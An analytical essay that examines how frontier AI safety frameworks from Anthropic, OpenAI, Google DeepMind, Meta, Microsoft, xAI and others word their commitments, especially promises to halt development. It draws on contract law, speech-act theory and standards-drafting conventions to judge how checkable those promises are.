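# Hedged and permissive verbs in frontier AI safety frameworks

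## What a verb in a safety framework commits a company to

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Most of these risks are large-scale. For example, a model might help someone build a biological weapon, mount cyberattacks, or automate AI research. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

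METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and the first one appeared that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish one each, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks. That count excludes similar documents from IBM and Samsung, which METR mentioned in the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements*.

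Most frameworks name capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards, and describe what the company does when a model reaches one. The company might protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, filter dangerous requests, hold back a release or stop development. Frameworks usually also cover when testing happens, who oversees it and how the document can change. METR found that all twelve frameworks include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and an update procedure, while nine include capability thresholds and eight include conditions for halting development.

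Such counts record whether a topic comes up, even in a sentence that obliges the company to do nothing, so a reader has to check the verbs to find out what a company has taken on. METR puts xAI among the nine developers with capability thresholds, yet the passage it quotes from xAI concerns "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize". METR's own headings also differ in strength, with the halting conditions described as "commitments" and the accountability measures as "intentions".

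### Ten models, seven tests

A useful way to check any sentence in a framework is the breach test, which means looking for an observable event that would show the company had broken it. Suppose a company releases ten models in a year and tests seven of them before release. The table gives the breach test's result for six versions of a sentence about testing that the company might have published that January.

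| Wording | Sentence | Breaches | What an outsider would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | "We will test every model before release." | Three | The release date of each model and the date of its test, if any |
| Attempt | "We aim to test every model before release." | Between none and three | Why three models went untested, and what a careful developer would have done |
| Plan | "We plan to test every model before release." | None, though the sentence was false if no such plan existed in January | What the company's schedules and budgets looked like in January |
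| Forecast | "We expect to test every model before release." | None, though the forecast turned out wrong | The test count for accuracy; internal records for whether the company believed it |
| Permissive | "We may test models before release." | None, and none at zero tests either | Nothing |
| Qualified | "We will test every model before release where feasible." | Between none and three | Whether testing was feasible for each of the three, and who decides that |

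Result wording is the only one of the six that lets a reader count breaches from dates alone, in this case because the promise includes the word "every" and a deadline. If the company had written "We will test our models before release", it could answer that it does test its models and cite seven examples. A promise with no deadline is even harder to break, because the company can always say it will keep it later.

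Frameworks vary a good deal in how easily outsiders can check their promises. METR quotes the startup Magic as committing to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities "prior to deploying frontier coding models". Anyone who sees such a model on sale can ask where the tests are. Under Amazon's framework, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses a threshold. That verb is equally firm, but an outsider can't tell an appropriate safeguard from an inappropriate one, and the only clear breach would be to apply none. A firm verb is therefore necessary for a checkable promise, but not sufficient.

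### Trying and succeeding

Contract lawyers distinguish a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of best efforts, and this distinction fits attempt wording well. UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules for private law, describes both duties in article 5.1.4 of its principles for international contracts. A party with the first duty "is bound to achieve that result", while a party with a duty of best efforts must do what "a reasonable person of the same kind in the same circumstances" would do.

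The official comments in UNILEX's *Preamble (Purpose of the Principles)*, part of a database on the principles, illustrate the difference with two distributors. One promises to sell 15,000 items in a year and sells 13,000, so it has failed, whatever the reason. The other promises its best efforts to expand sales but names no quantity. It must do what a reasonable firm in its position would do, such as advertise, visit customers and provide proper service, and poor sales alone do not prove that it failed to do so. In another of the comments' examples, a builder who promises that "the work will be completed before 31 December" must meet that date, while one who undertakes "to try to complete" the work by then has a duty of best efforts.

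On this reading, a company that tests seven of its ten models has not necessarily broken the commitment "we aim to test every model". There may be no breach if the three untested models had a new capability that no existing test covered, but there are probably three breaches if the company skipped the tests to launch a week before a rival. Under the comments, a highly specialised firm is also expected to do more than a less sophisticated one, which would weaken any plea of inexperience by a leading AI laboratory.

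UNIDROIT's next article helps determine when attempt wording is reasonable. One factor it lists for telling the two duties apart is the degree of risk normally involved in reaching the result. In the comments' example, 22% of past satellite launches failed, so a space agency that undertakes to put a satellite into orbit cannot be taken to guarantee success. Delivering 20 tons of steel on 30 June involves no special risk, so the supplier is bound to deliver it. Some commitments in safety frameworks resemble the satellite launch. No company can be sure of keeping every thief away from its model weights, so "aim to" is accurate there. Publishing a report, or running a test that the company has already designed, is much closer to the steel delivery. "Aim to" before such an act mainly leaves the company room not to do it, rather than reflecting real doubt about whether it can. Trans-Lex's *Best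 efforts undertakings*, a commentary on international commercial law, notes that commercial contracts also sometimes include best efforts clauses to weaken the debtor's main duty where the outcome is uncertain.

The analogy is limited because a safety framework is ordinarily not a contract. No customer has paid for the promise, and there may be no court in which to argue over what a reasonable developer would have done. Still, a reader can fairly take "aim to" as a promise of reasonable effort. The phrase may seem weaker than "best efforts", since people can aim at things half-heartedly, but under the UNIDROIT comments the plain word "try" creates a full duty of best efforts. A company that means less than reasonable effort also has little reason to put the sentence in a safety document.

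### Promising, intending and predicting

The difficulty with plan and forecast wording is that the company describes itself without clearly undertaking anything. The philosopher John Searle gave the standard account of the difference in *Speech Acts* (1969), which treats utterances as things people do. In Searle's analysis, a speaker who makes a promise must talk about their own future act and intend to do it. The hearer must want the act, and it must not be obvious that the speaker would do it anyway. Above all, the utterance must count as taking on an obligation to do it.

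Only that last condition is essential to a promise. Someone who promises without intending to act is still obliged to act, whereas a statement of intention creates no such obligation. If a company writes "We plan to test every model" in January and honestly drops the plan in June, the sentence was still true when published. Searle later criticised J. L. Austin, the founder of speech-act theory, for listing "intend" among the verbs that commit a speaker to a course of action.

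Searle also distinguished utterances by whether the world is supposed to match the words or the words are supposed to match the world. Someone who makes a promise is responsible for making the world match it, while a prediction is mistaken if it does not match the world. So if the ten-model company promised its tests and runs only seven, its conduct is at fault, and it owes three more tests or an excuse. If it only forecast them, its estimate is at fault, and it owes at most a correction. A weather forecaster who predicts sun and gets rain also owes at most a correction, but the forecaster does not control the weather. A company that "expects" to run its own tests is predicting something it will itself decide, which is an odd thing to publish unless the company wants to keep the decision open.

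A serious objection to reading these verbs so strictly is that people often promise indirectly, as Searle recognised. A neighbour who looks at a broken fence and says "I intend to do it for you" has in effect made a promise, and it would be shabby to deny it later because of the wording. A company that fills a safety framework with "we plan to", publishes it to reassure the public and accepts credit for it may likewise have promised more than the words literally state.

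The strength of the objection depends on the rest of the document. If a framework uses "plan to" throughout, a reader can fairly suspect that this is just how the company writes promises, but if it switches between "will" and "plan to", the change presumably means something. UNIDROIT's rules on interpretation support this approach, since they require a term to be read in the light of the whole document. Where terms supplied by one party are unclear, under article 4.6 the preferred reading is the one that goes against that party. Because developers write their frameworks alone, on that principle real doubt about whether a sentence promises anything should count against the company. However, a clear "plan to" beside a clear "will" leaves little doubt.

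### Permissions a company gives itself

"We may test models before release" fails the breach test completely. The company was free to test or not test its models before it published the sentence, and it is just as free afterwards. A permission changes something when it comes from somebody with authority over the recipient, as when a landlord tells a tenant that pets are allowed, but here the company is permitting itself to do something nobody had forbidden.

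The UNIDROIT comments describe a close parallel, in which two parties sign a document that binds one of them to a sale only if it chooses to sell. The comments conclude that the would-be seller has no obligation, "not even a conditional one", because the sale depends entirely on its own free choice. "We may pause development if we consider it necessary" has the same structure, as does "We will pause development if we decide to", despite its firmer verb.

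Such sentences can still be useful as notice. A company that writes "we may delay a release if tests raise concerns" warns customers not to plan around the release date and tells employees that they can propose a delay. But the sentence doesn't oblige the company to delay, so a critic can't cite it as a broken commitment if the company releases on schedule.

Permissive wording can also narrow a commitment. If a framework says "We will publish our test results" and then "We may withhold details that could help an attacker", the second sentence makes an exception to the first. The company gave up some freedom when it promised to publish, and the permission restores part of it. Readers who skip over "may" as filler will miss such exceptions, which they can find by checking whether a permission limits a nearby duty.

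The word "only" can turn a permissive verb such as "can" into a prohibition. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, provided that "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". This sentence forbids the release of any model with a higher score, and a single such release would break the commitment.

### Who decides what is feasible

Qualifiers such as "where feasible" and "as appropriate" keep the verb but reduce the set of cases it covers. How much they reduce it depends on whether the condition is a fact about the world or a judgement by the company. Feasibility is at least partly a fact. An outside expert with enough information on computing capacity, staff and deadlines could say whether the company had been able to test a particular model. "As appropriate" is much harder to check because it does not say what would make a test appropriate.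 "Where we judge it feasible" makes the condition the company's own judgement, so an outsider would have to show what its managers thought, which is much harder than showing that its engineers could have run the test.

The UNIDROIT comments contrast a seller who is free to decide whether to sell with a merger that depends on approval by one company's board, which by law cannot refuse unreasonably. The merger agreement does create a conditional obligation, even though one side makes the decision, because that side cannot decide just as it likes. By the same reasoning, "where appropriate" has some force if the framework gives criteria for what is appropriate or names someone independent to rule on it. Otherwise, the company can nearly always conclude that the action was not appropriate in the case at hand.

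A company can also make a commitment infeasible through its own decisions. Suppose the ten-model company gave its test team no computing time in October, scheduled three releases for November, and then said that testing them had not been feasible. In contracts, UNIDROIT's article 5.3.3 prevents a party that blocks a condition in bad faith from relying on its not being met, and most people would judge the company the same way. But an outsider who sees only the three untested models and the words "where feasible" would not know that the company withheld the computing time, so the last column of the table matters as much as the number of breaches.

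### Verbs with two readings

Up to this point each verb has had one meaning. Several of the commonest ones have two.

"Will" can express a promise or a prediction. "We will test the next model in March" might be a commitment or just a description of the schedule. Some drafters of technical standards distrust the word for this reason. *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*, drafting guidance from the engineers' association IEEE, bars "will" from mandatory requirements and keeps it for statements of fact. Safety frameworks instead use "will" for many of their firmest commitments. The context usually makes it clear that the company is making a promise, especially when the sentence describes what it does if a model proves dangerous.

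"May" can give permission or express uncertainty. xAI's "procedures that xAI may utilize" could mean that xAI allows itself to use them, or that it does not yet know whether it will. Neither reading creates a duty, so the ambiguity matters little in that sentence. It matters more when "may" is negated. "We may not release a model until testing is complete" could forbid an earlier release or warn customers that the model could be late. Releasing the model before testing is complete would break the prohibition, but it would only show that the warning was unnecessary.

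"Should" can recommend or require. In *The Deontic Gap*, a study of verbs of obligation in AI-written text, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) say it commonly expresses a recommendation or morally tinged advice. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing about industrial standards, warned that judges and contract partners might treat even a recommendation as something a firm ought to have followed.

### Documents that fix their verbs in advance

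Writers of technical standards met these problems long ago, and they usually address them with a list of defined terms. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) provides one for the documents that specify how the internet works. MUST marks an "absolute requirement". SHOULD means that there may be valid reasons to ignore an item, but that anyone who does so has to understand and weigh the full implications first. MAY means "truly optional".

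SHOULD as defined is more demanding than the everyday word. If the ten-model company were working under that definition, leaving three models untested would not by itself establish a breach, but leaving them untested with no record that anyone had weighed the consequences would look very much like one. MAY also differs from a company's permission to itself, because one party's option creates a duty for others. One maker of internet software may leave out an optional feature, but both it and the makers that include the feature MUST then be prepared to work with each other.

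Bradner had remarked that the key words "are often capitalized", which left readers wondering what a lowercase "must" meant. Twenty years later, Leiba (2017) clarified in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* that the special meanings apply only to words in capitals, and that lowercase words keep their normal English sense. Leiba added that a text can set requirements without using the key words at all.

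The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2021) define these verbs differently for their own drafters. "Shall" states a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Drafters use "must" only for constraints from outside the document, such as a national law that buildings withstand earthquakes. So "must" states an absolute requirement in an internet standard but gives background information in an ISO one, and readers cannot tell which is meant unless they know which definitions apply.

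In the 2018 edition of its drafting rules, ISO/IEC replaced "need not" with "may not" to say that someone does not have to do something, although many readers would take "may not" as a ban. In the 2021 edition, ISO/IEC dropped negative permissions because they were ambiguous and told drafters to rewrite such sentences. Menzies (2021), presenting the new edition at a webinar, listed this among its main changes.

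The ISO/IEC rules also contain something close to the breach test. The 2018 edition defines a requirement by criteria that someone can objectively verify, and it bans phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because they are subjective. Much of the result wording in safety frameworks would not comply, including Amazon's "appropriate safeguards" and OpenAI's rule, as METR quotes it, against deploying highly capable models until the associated risks "are sufficiently minimized". A standards committee can specify the strength of a table leg because engineers know how to measure it, whereas developers wrote their frameworks while the methods for measuring a model's risk were still immature. That explains some of the vagueness, but not vagueness about acts that anyone can check, such as whether a test took place.

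Safety frameworks do not seem to define their verbs. METR found nine elements common to the twelve frameworks, and verb definitions are not among them. The agreement behind many of the frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archive copy in AGORA), defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but none of its verbs, though it uses most of the wordings in the table within about a page. Companies "will" assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Their assessments "should" consider outside evaluations. They affirm a commitment "to work toward information sharing", and their approaches "may evolve in the future".

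Under the Seoul text, companies will "set out explicit processes they intend to follow" if a model's risks reach the thresholds they have defined. This clause requires companies to set out the processes but only to intend to follow them. A company that publishes its processes has met the requirement, and later departing from them does not breach that clause. Similarly, a company that writes "we will aim to test every model" promises only to try. The Seoul text is firmer about the extreme case where no safeguard can keep risks below the thresholds, in which companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

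None of these keys makes a document binding. According to the ISO/IEC rules, a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it until a contract or a law refers to it. California's Senate Bill 53 now does this with the frameworks of large AI developers. A key only ensures that once somebody has to comply, both sides know which sentences are requirements.

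## How twelve developers word the promise to stop

The promise in a safety framework that is hardest for a company to keep is to halt work on a model, or withhold it from customers, because the safeguards are not good enough. Keeping it could put the company months behind its rivals, so a company that wanted flexibility would have a strong reason to hedge here. The wordings are also easy to compare, because all twelve developers with published frameworks have signed the same text on this promise.

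### The Seoul commitment

The Seoul agreement of 2024 uses the verb "commit". In AGORA's copy, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case where "mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". They are promising a result, and the promise covers both development and deployment. Releasing even one model whose risks no safeguard could keep below the thresholds would break it.

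The condition is narrower than it appears. Suppose a developer knows how to fix a dangerous model but wants to launch before the fix is ready. Mitigations could be applied, so this sentence does not clearly forbid the launch. The previous sentence addresses the case by having companies develop and deploy further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". But it describes processes companies "intend to follow", and the words "they assess" leave the judgement to the company.

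Each company also sets its own thresholds. The signatories agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which comes close to recommending the breach test. A company that sets no thresholds fails a separate duty to set them out, but nothing can trigger its promise to stop. This may be true of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. METR does not count their frameworks among those with capability thresholds, although the Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold.

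Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Those six therefore had no published framework specifying what the Seoul sentence leaves open.

### The twelve wordings

The table gives each developer's wording. For Meta and Microsoft, the wording comes from the 2026 versions of their frameworks, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*. xAI's comes from Stelling and colleagues, who quote it and also supply several of the entries on who decides. METR collected the other wordings in December 2025.

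| Developer and version | Wording | Kind | Condition | Qualifier | Who decides, or who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 (replaced in 2026) | "we will pause training" | Result | A model in training matches one that needs stronger security, and that security is missing | Security must be "sufficient for the model" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, 2 | "halt further development" | Result, as an instruction | A model reaches the "Critical" threshold before OpenAI has specified safeguards for it | The instruction is one of several "safeguard guidelines" | Chief executive or a delegate |
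| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | External deployments "take place only after" a review | Result, as a present-tense rule | The model reaches a capability threshold | The case for its safety must be "adequate" | "the appropriate governance function" |
| Meta, 2 (2026) | "will only continue development" if safeguards work | Result | The model reaches the "critical" threshold | "acceptable levels" in one place, "moderate or lower" in another | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
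| Microsoft, February 2026 | "we will pause development and deployment" | Result | Microsoft identifies a risk it cannot mitigate | "sufficiently" | Executive officers or their delegates (2025 version) |
| Amazon | "we will not deploy the model" | Result | The model reaches a threshold and its safeguards fall short | "appropriately" | A senior vice president, the chief security officer and legal counsel see the results |
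| xAI, August 2025 | "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Permissive | A system poses a risk | "material and unjustifiable" | Few details |
| NVIDIA | "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" | Description, no promise | NVIDIA detects a potential risk | "when necessary" | Risk management teams with authority to intervene |
| G42 | Deployment "must be restricted"; development "must be paused" | Result | Safeguards miss the required level | "restricted" may mean less than stopped | Frontier AI Governance Board sees the results |
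| Cohere | No halting condition, by METR's count | None | None | None | Chief scientist, by delegation from the chief executive |
| Naver | "should only deploy AI systems if" safeguards work | Recommendation | Safeguards have not "proven effective" | None | The board or its risk management committee |
| Magic | "we will halt further model development" | Result | The model passes set benchmark scores before Magic's danger tests are ready | Tests must be "adequate" | An internal team runs the tests |

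Most of the verbs are firm, and only xAI's is permissive. Eight of the twelve developers use result wording, although in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

The promises differ more in what they cover. By METR's count, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have halting conditions for both development and deployment, as the Seoul text does. Those of Amazon, Naver and xAI have them only for deployment, those of Magic and NVIDIA only for development, and Cohere's for neither.

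METR's count involves some judgement. As evidence that Google DeepMind would halt development, METR quotes a passage on when risk is acceptable for further work, but the passage contains no verb for stopping. METR leaves Magic out of the deployment count, although Magic writes that safeguards "will be required in order to make our models available for wide use" if its danger tests are triggered.

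These promises are hard to check mainly because they describe safeguards with words such as "sufficient", "adequate" and "appropriate". Stelling and colleagues looked for measurable standards, such as a rule that jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its refusals) must succeed less than 1% of the time, and found none in any of the twelve frameworks. xAI, which uses the weakest verb for shutting a system down, comes closest. Its framework requires a system to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark before release.

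### Meta drops the word "stop"

Meta's first framework was unusually blunt. Meta (2025) wrote "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. A table listed the responses to the three risk levels as "Stop development", "Do not release" and "Release".

In April 2026 Meta replaced the first two of these with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations", and removed the sentence about stopping. Meta now says it "will only continue development" of a critical model if it has completed its risk assessments and defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

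"We will stop unless the safeguards work" and "we will continue only if the safeguards work" forbid the same thing, although the second sounds like a retreat. Evidence that Meta was still developing a critical model without working safeguards would show a breach of either promise.

The conditions around Meta's promise to stop changed more than its logic, and they mostly became stricter. Under the 2025 version, a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's threat scenarios, so a model that only matched help available elsewhere would not count. Now a model counts if continued development "could substantially contribute" to one. The 2025 version also let Meta resume work once it had identified adequate mitigations. Now Meta must implement and validate them first.

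The old version also allowed Meta to restart paused development without new safeguards. Meta would first investigate whether other barriers still stood between the model and a catastrophe. If they did, it would add new threat scenarios to the framework and reassess the model against them.

Meta also now names the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk as the person who approves a deployment, where the first version named only "a leadership team". Meta calls the new version "more rigorous" in its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), and that description is mostly fair for the promise to stop.

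The table of thresholds in Meta's new text allows development of a critical model to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", while the accompanying text requires "moderate or lower". A company that wanted to continue development could cite the first phrase. The second should prevail under the UNIDROIT rule that unclear terms count against the party that supplied them, but Meta could remove the ambiguity by using one phrase in both places.

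### Microsoft keeps its sentence and changes its tests

Microsoft's promise is the same in both versions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) states that if the company identifies "a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate", it "will pause development and deployment" until mitigation practices catch up.

Microsoft's framework partly defines "sufficiently". After applying safeguards, Microsoft re-evaluates the model to make sure that its dangerous capabilities rate low or medium on a scale in an appendix. An outsider who saw a "high" rating for a model already on sale would have a strong case that Microsoft had broken its promise. However, Microsoft assigns the ratings itself, and under the 2025 version its executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on deployment. The recommendation they receive must include arguments that the model has reached low or medium risk and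 that its marginal benefits outweigh any remaining risk.

The promise applies only to risks that Microsoft identifies, so its reach depends on how often and how widely the company looks for them. Both changed between the 2025 and 2026 versions, although comparing the two pause sentences would not show it. In 2025 Microsoft committed to repeating its in-depth assessment of a model at least every six months. In the 2026 version, it repeats that assessment only if the deployed model's risk profile changes materially, although a lighter screening still takes place at least every six months. Over the same period, Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the three dangerous capabilities it already tracked.

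### Firm verbs with gaps at Amazon, G42 and Magic

Amazon's promise covers only deployment. If a model reaches a threshold and the safeguards cannot "appropriately mitigate the risks", Amazon will not deploy the model until it has found and implemented better ones. Amazon may keep training the model in the meantime, and someone could still steal its weights. Amazon gives "preventing reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors" as an example of appropriate mitigation. A tester with access to the model could at least try to elicit the capability, so the promise is easier to check than the word "appropriately" suggests.

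G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, is the only one of the twelve to use "must" in its promise to stop. If the safeguards on a released product fall short, "the model's deployment must be restricted", and if the security around the weights falls short, further development "must be paused". The requirement to pause is clear, but G42 could arguably meet the requirement to restrict deployment by cutting off a few customers and still selling to the rest.

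G42 does better than most at letting someone check its compliance. Stelling and colleagues report that it commits to annual external audits of whether it follows its framework. An auditor could find out whether security had fallen short of the required level and whether development continued anyway, which outsiders usually cannot tell.

Magic's clearest promise concerns its tests for dangerous capabilities. The company says "we will halt further model development until our dangerous capability evaluations are ready" if its models pass set benchmark scores before it has developed adequate tests. This promise does well on the breach test because benchmark scores are numbers and the tests either exist or do not, though "adequate" leaves some room for argument. Magic is less definite about what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. It will adopt safety measures that "include delaying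 or pausing development in the worst case", so a pause is one option among several, and Magic decides what counts as the worst case.

### NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere

NVIDIA's framework has no verb that commits the company to stopping. It describes an approach based on early detection of risks, "coupled with mechanisms to pause development when necessary". As long as such mechanisms existed, that description would be true even if NVIDIA never used them. NVIDIA uses firmer wording for models that show frontier capabilities before deployment, writing that "we will initially restrict access to model weights to essential personnel".

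Naver, a South Korean internet company, changes verbs from one sentence to the next. It "must implement appropriate guardrails" once it has identified a system's risks, but it "should only deploy AI systems if those safeguards have proven effective". If the change is deliberate, Naver is required to build safeguards but only advised to wait until they work, which is an odd order of priority. The change may be accidental, because the next sentence is hard to follow. It says that some systems for special purposes may "require safety guardrails in place, in which case AI systems should not be deployed". Taken literally, this bars the deployment of any special-purpose system that needs guardrails, but Naver presumably means that deployment should wait until the guardrails are ready.

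Cohere has signed the Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot contain, but METR found no halting condition in Cohere's framework. The framework's scope partly explains this. Cohere concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, and it rejects autonomous AI as a risk category, arguing that studies of it lack methodological maturity. It therefore has little reason to plan a halt for that risk. But this does not explain why the framework has no halting condition for risks that Cohere does accept, such as malware.

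### What a scored comparison adds

SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, has tried to quantify such differences. In its study, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance.

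Two researchers scored each pair from 0 to 100%, and two others then reviewed the scores for consistency. Zero means that the company does not mention the matter, 50% that it covers the matter moderately well but leaves important gaps, and 100% that its treatment is exemplary. The figures below come from the study's third version, completed in 2026, but describe the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft.

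The scoring rules give "we may consider" a lower score than "we will". The stated reason is that a framework should let people scrutinise a company's practices before a risk materialises, and discretionary language makes that harder. The rules do not fix how much a hedge lowers the score, so the scorers had to judge each case. On some criteria, a company could make up for a hedged promise by letting outside auditors verify what it does.

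Overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI has 33%, G42 24% and Meta 21%. A company that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion would reach 51%, which suggests that much of the shortfall is a matter of choice. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, a connection disclosed in the study, so G42's third place deserves some caution.

Wording affects at least one ranking, in which Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues attribute this partly to Google DeepMind's heavier use of phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Two broader ratings, AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, place Google DeepMind higher. The winter 2025 edition of the index used 33 indicators, many about conduct outside the framework, so a framework's wording can have only a limited effect on the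 index's grades.

The study scores twelve developers on whether they have a clear policy of halting development when safeguards miss the required level. Four scored 50%, the highest mark, and the other eight scored 25% or less. The four appear to be OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which the study discusses in turn. It faults OpenAI for not covering the withdrawal of models already released, and Anthropic for using softer language about deployment than about training. It considers Meta's commitment clear, but objects that the "uniquely enable" condition compares a model with what already exists instead of assessing the harm it could do. It describes xAI's commitment as "heavily hedged".

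If those are the four, xAI's "may temporarily fully shut down" would, oddly, outscore Microsoft's "will pause" and G42's "must be paused". Similarly, on the criterion about checking that safeguards still work after release, Google DeepMind has the top score, 75%, for the same "may be updated if deemed necessary" that counts against it elsewhere. Most likely, companies earn points mainly for addressing a topic explicitly and lose fewer for hedging than the rule suggests. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how firmly a company has committed itself on any single point.

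Stelling and colleagues also conclude that most frameworks use discretionary language for pausing, in phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". This is too strong a description of the main verbs, since eight of the twelve wordings in the table are firm, but it fits the surrounding text better. In its section on safeguards, for example, Microsoft promises that it "will pause", but in its section on testing it describes a process that "allows for pause, review, and the application of mitigations as appropriate".

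The finding is strongest on who decides. OpenAI's leadership can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards, and at Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made "the ultimate determination". According to the study, companies also often promise future safeguards without specifying them. This weakens even a firm promise to stop, because nobody can show that safeguards fell short of a standard the company had not yet written.

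The paper acknowledges that scoring takes judgement, and that reasonable people could disagree over whether a passage earns 25% or 50%. Its third version also gives OpenAI 35% for governance in the results but 39% in the discussion. The higher figure would bring OpenAI level with Anthropic overall, so the one-point gap between them means very little.

The scores also measure what companies write rather than what they do, so a careful company with a thin document scores badly and one that breaks its well-written promises scores well. The study gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests and limits) after committing to share its evaluation results. The benchmark, which the study calls "aspirational", borrows from industries that had decades to develop their practices, so 18% is not evidence that the typical company is doing 18% of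 what it reasonably could.

The comparison above is not a count of verbs. Stelling and colleagues review earlier comparisons that either describe what frameworks contain or grade their adequacy, and their review mentions no count of "will", "should" and "may" across the twelve documents. Such a count would be easy to produce but hard to interpret, because Microsoft's and Amazon's pause sentences would both count as "will" although only Microsoft's covers development.

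### Internal guide or public promise

How much the hedges matter depends on which of two possible functions described by Stelling and colleagues a framework serves. It can help a company learn, by recording its current approach while methods for measuring and reducing risk are still immature, or it can make the company accountable, by giving regulators and the public specific commitments to check. Hedged wording undermines accountability but suits learning, because a team that expects to revise its methods next year has good reason not to promise them today. Stelling and colleagues do not say which function frameworks ought to serve, but they find that current ones look more like tools for learning.

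Hedging is harder to justify for the promise to stop than for testing methods. A company may need to learn how to recognise a model that is dangerous and that it cannot make safe, but it does not need to learn whether to hold back a model it believes is like that. This uncertainty justifies flexible conditions more than a flexible verb. The promise also matters most when a launch is valuable and rivals are close, which is when "may" gives the least support to employees who want to stop.

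The companies have also accepted the second function in writing. In Seoul they undertook to develop and deploy their models responsibly and to "demonstrate how they have achieved this by publishing a safety framework". They agreed to three outcomes, one of which is that they are "accountable for safely developing and deploying" those models. The same text allows them to change their approaches if they publicly explain why. A company that wants flexibility can therefore make a firm promise now and give its reasons later if it changes the promise.

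## Google DeepMind's use of "aim to" and "may" from 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind published *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) on 17 May 2024, the week before the Seoul summit. It released *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) in February 2025, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) that September and *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) in April 2026. Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September 2026, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026). Several sentences recur across the versions with different verbs, and these changes show where the company tightened or loosened its wording.

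All four versions are built around capability thresholds, which the company calls "critical capability levels". "Early warning evaluations" are meant to flag a model before it reaches one.

### The missing word "commit"

The day after version 1.0 came out, Zach Stein-Perlman objected in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (2024) that the framework contains no commitments, and that it often uses "aim" and never uses "commit".

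Stein-Perlman is right about the wording. "Commit" does not occur in the main text of version 1.0, while forms of "aim" occur seven times. Four describe the purpose of the protocols, the target of a safeguard or topics for future versions. In the other three, the company says it aims to put the framework into effect by early 2025 (twice) and to test its models at set intervals (once).

The text does contain some commitments, contrary to the claim that it has none. It uses "we will" nine times, and a company can make a promise without using the word "commit". For example, Google DeepMind wrote that when a model reaches the evaluation thresholds, "we will formulate a response plan". If a model reached them and the company made no plan, it would have broken that promise. Some of the nine are very weak promises, though, such as "We will also explore how to appropriately involve" independent third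 parties.

Stein-Perlman's objection to the content is stronger. Version 1.0 describes five levels of security and four levels of deployment safeguards but does not match any of them to a capability threshold, so a response plan that did almost nothing would have satisfied the promise to write one. Stein-Perlman concluded that the framework was too imprecise for anyone to commit to most of it.

Mowshowitz (2024), in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, agreed with most of this and compared the testing intervals. Google DeepMind was "aiming" to test its models each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for efficiency gains) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Its verb was weaker and its interval longer than those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which by Mowshowitz's account had said they would test at every fourfold and every twofold increase, respectively.

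### Weakness or care

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher later named among the developers of version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025), replied to Stein-Perlman in the comments. Shah wrote that the company preferred to try the framework out for a while and fix any problems, since the science was at an early stage. Shah was also happy that the leadership of Google and Google DeepMind "takes commitments seriously" and thinks carefully about which ones to make. Shah added that the company was already testing for dangerous capabilities without having promised to, and had published results for Gemini 1.5.

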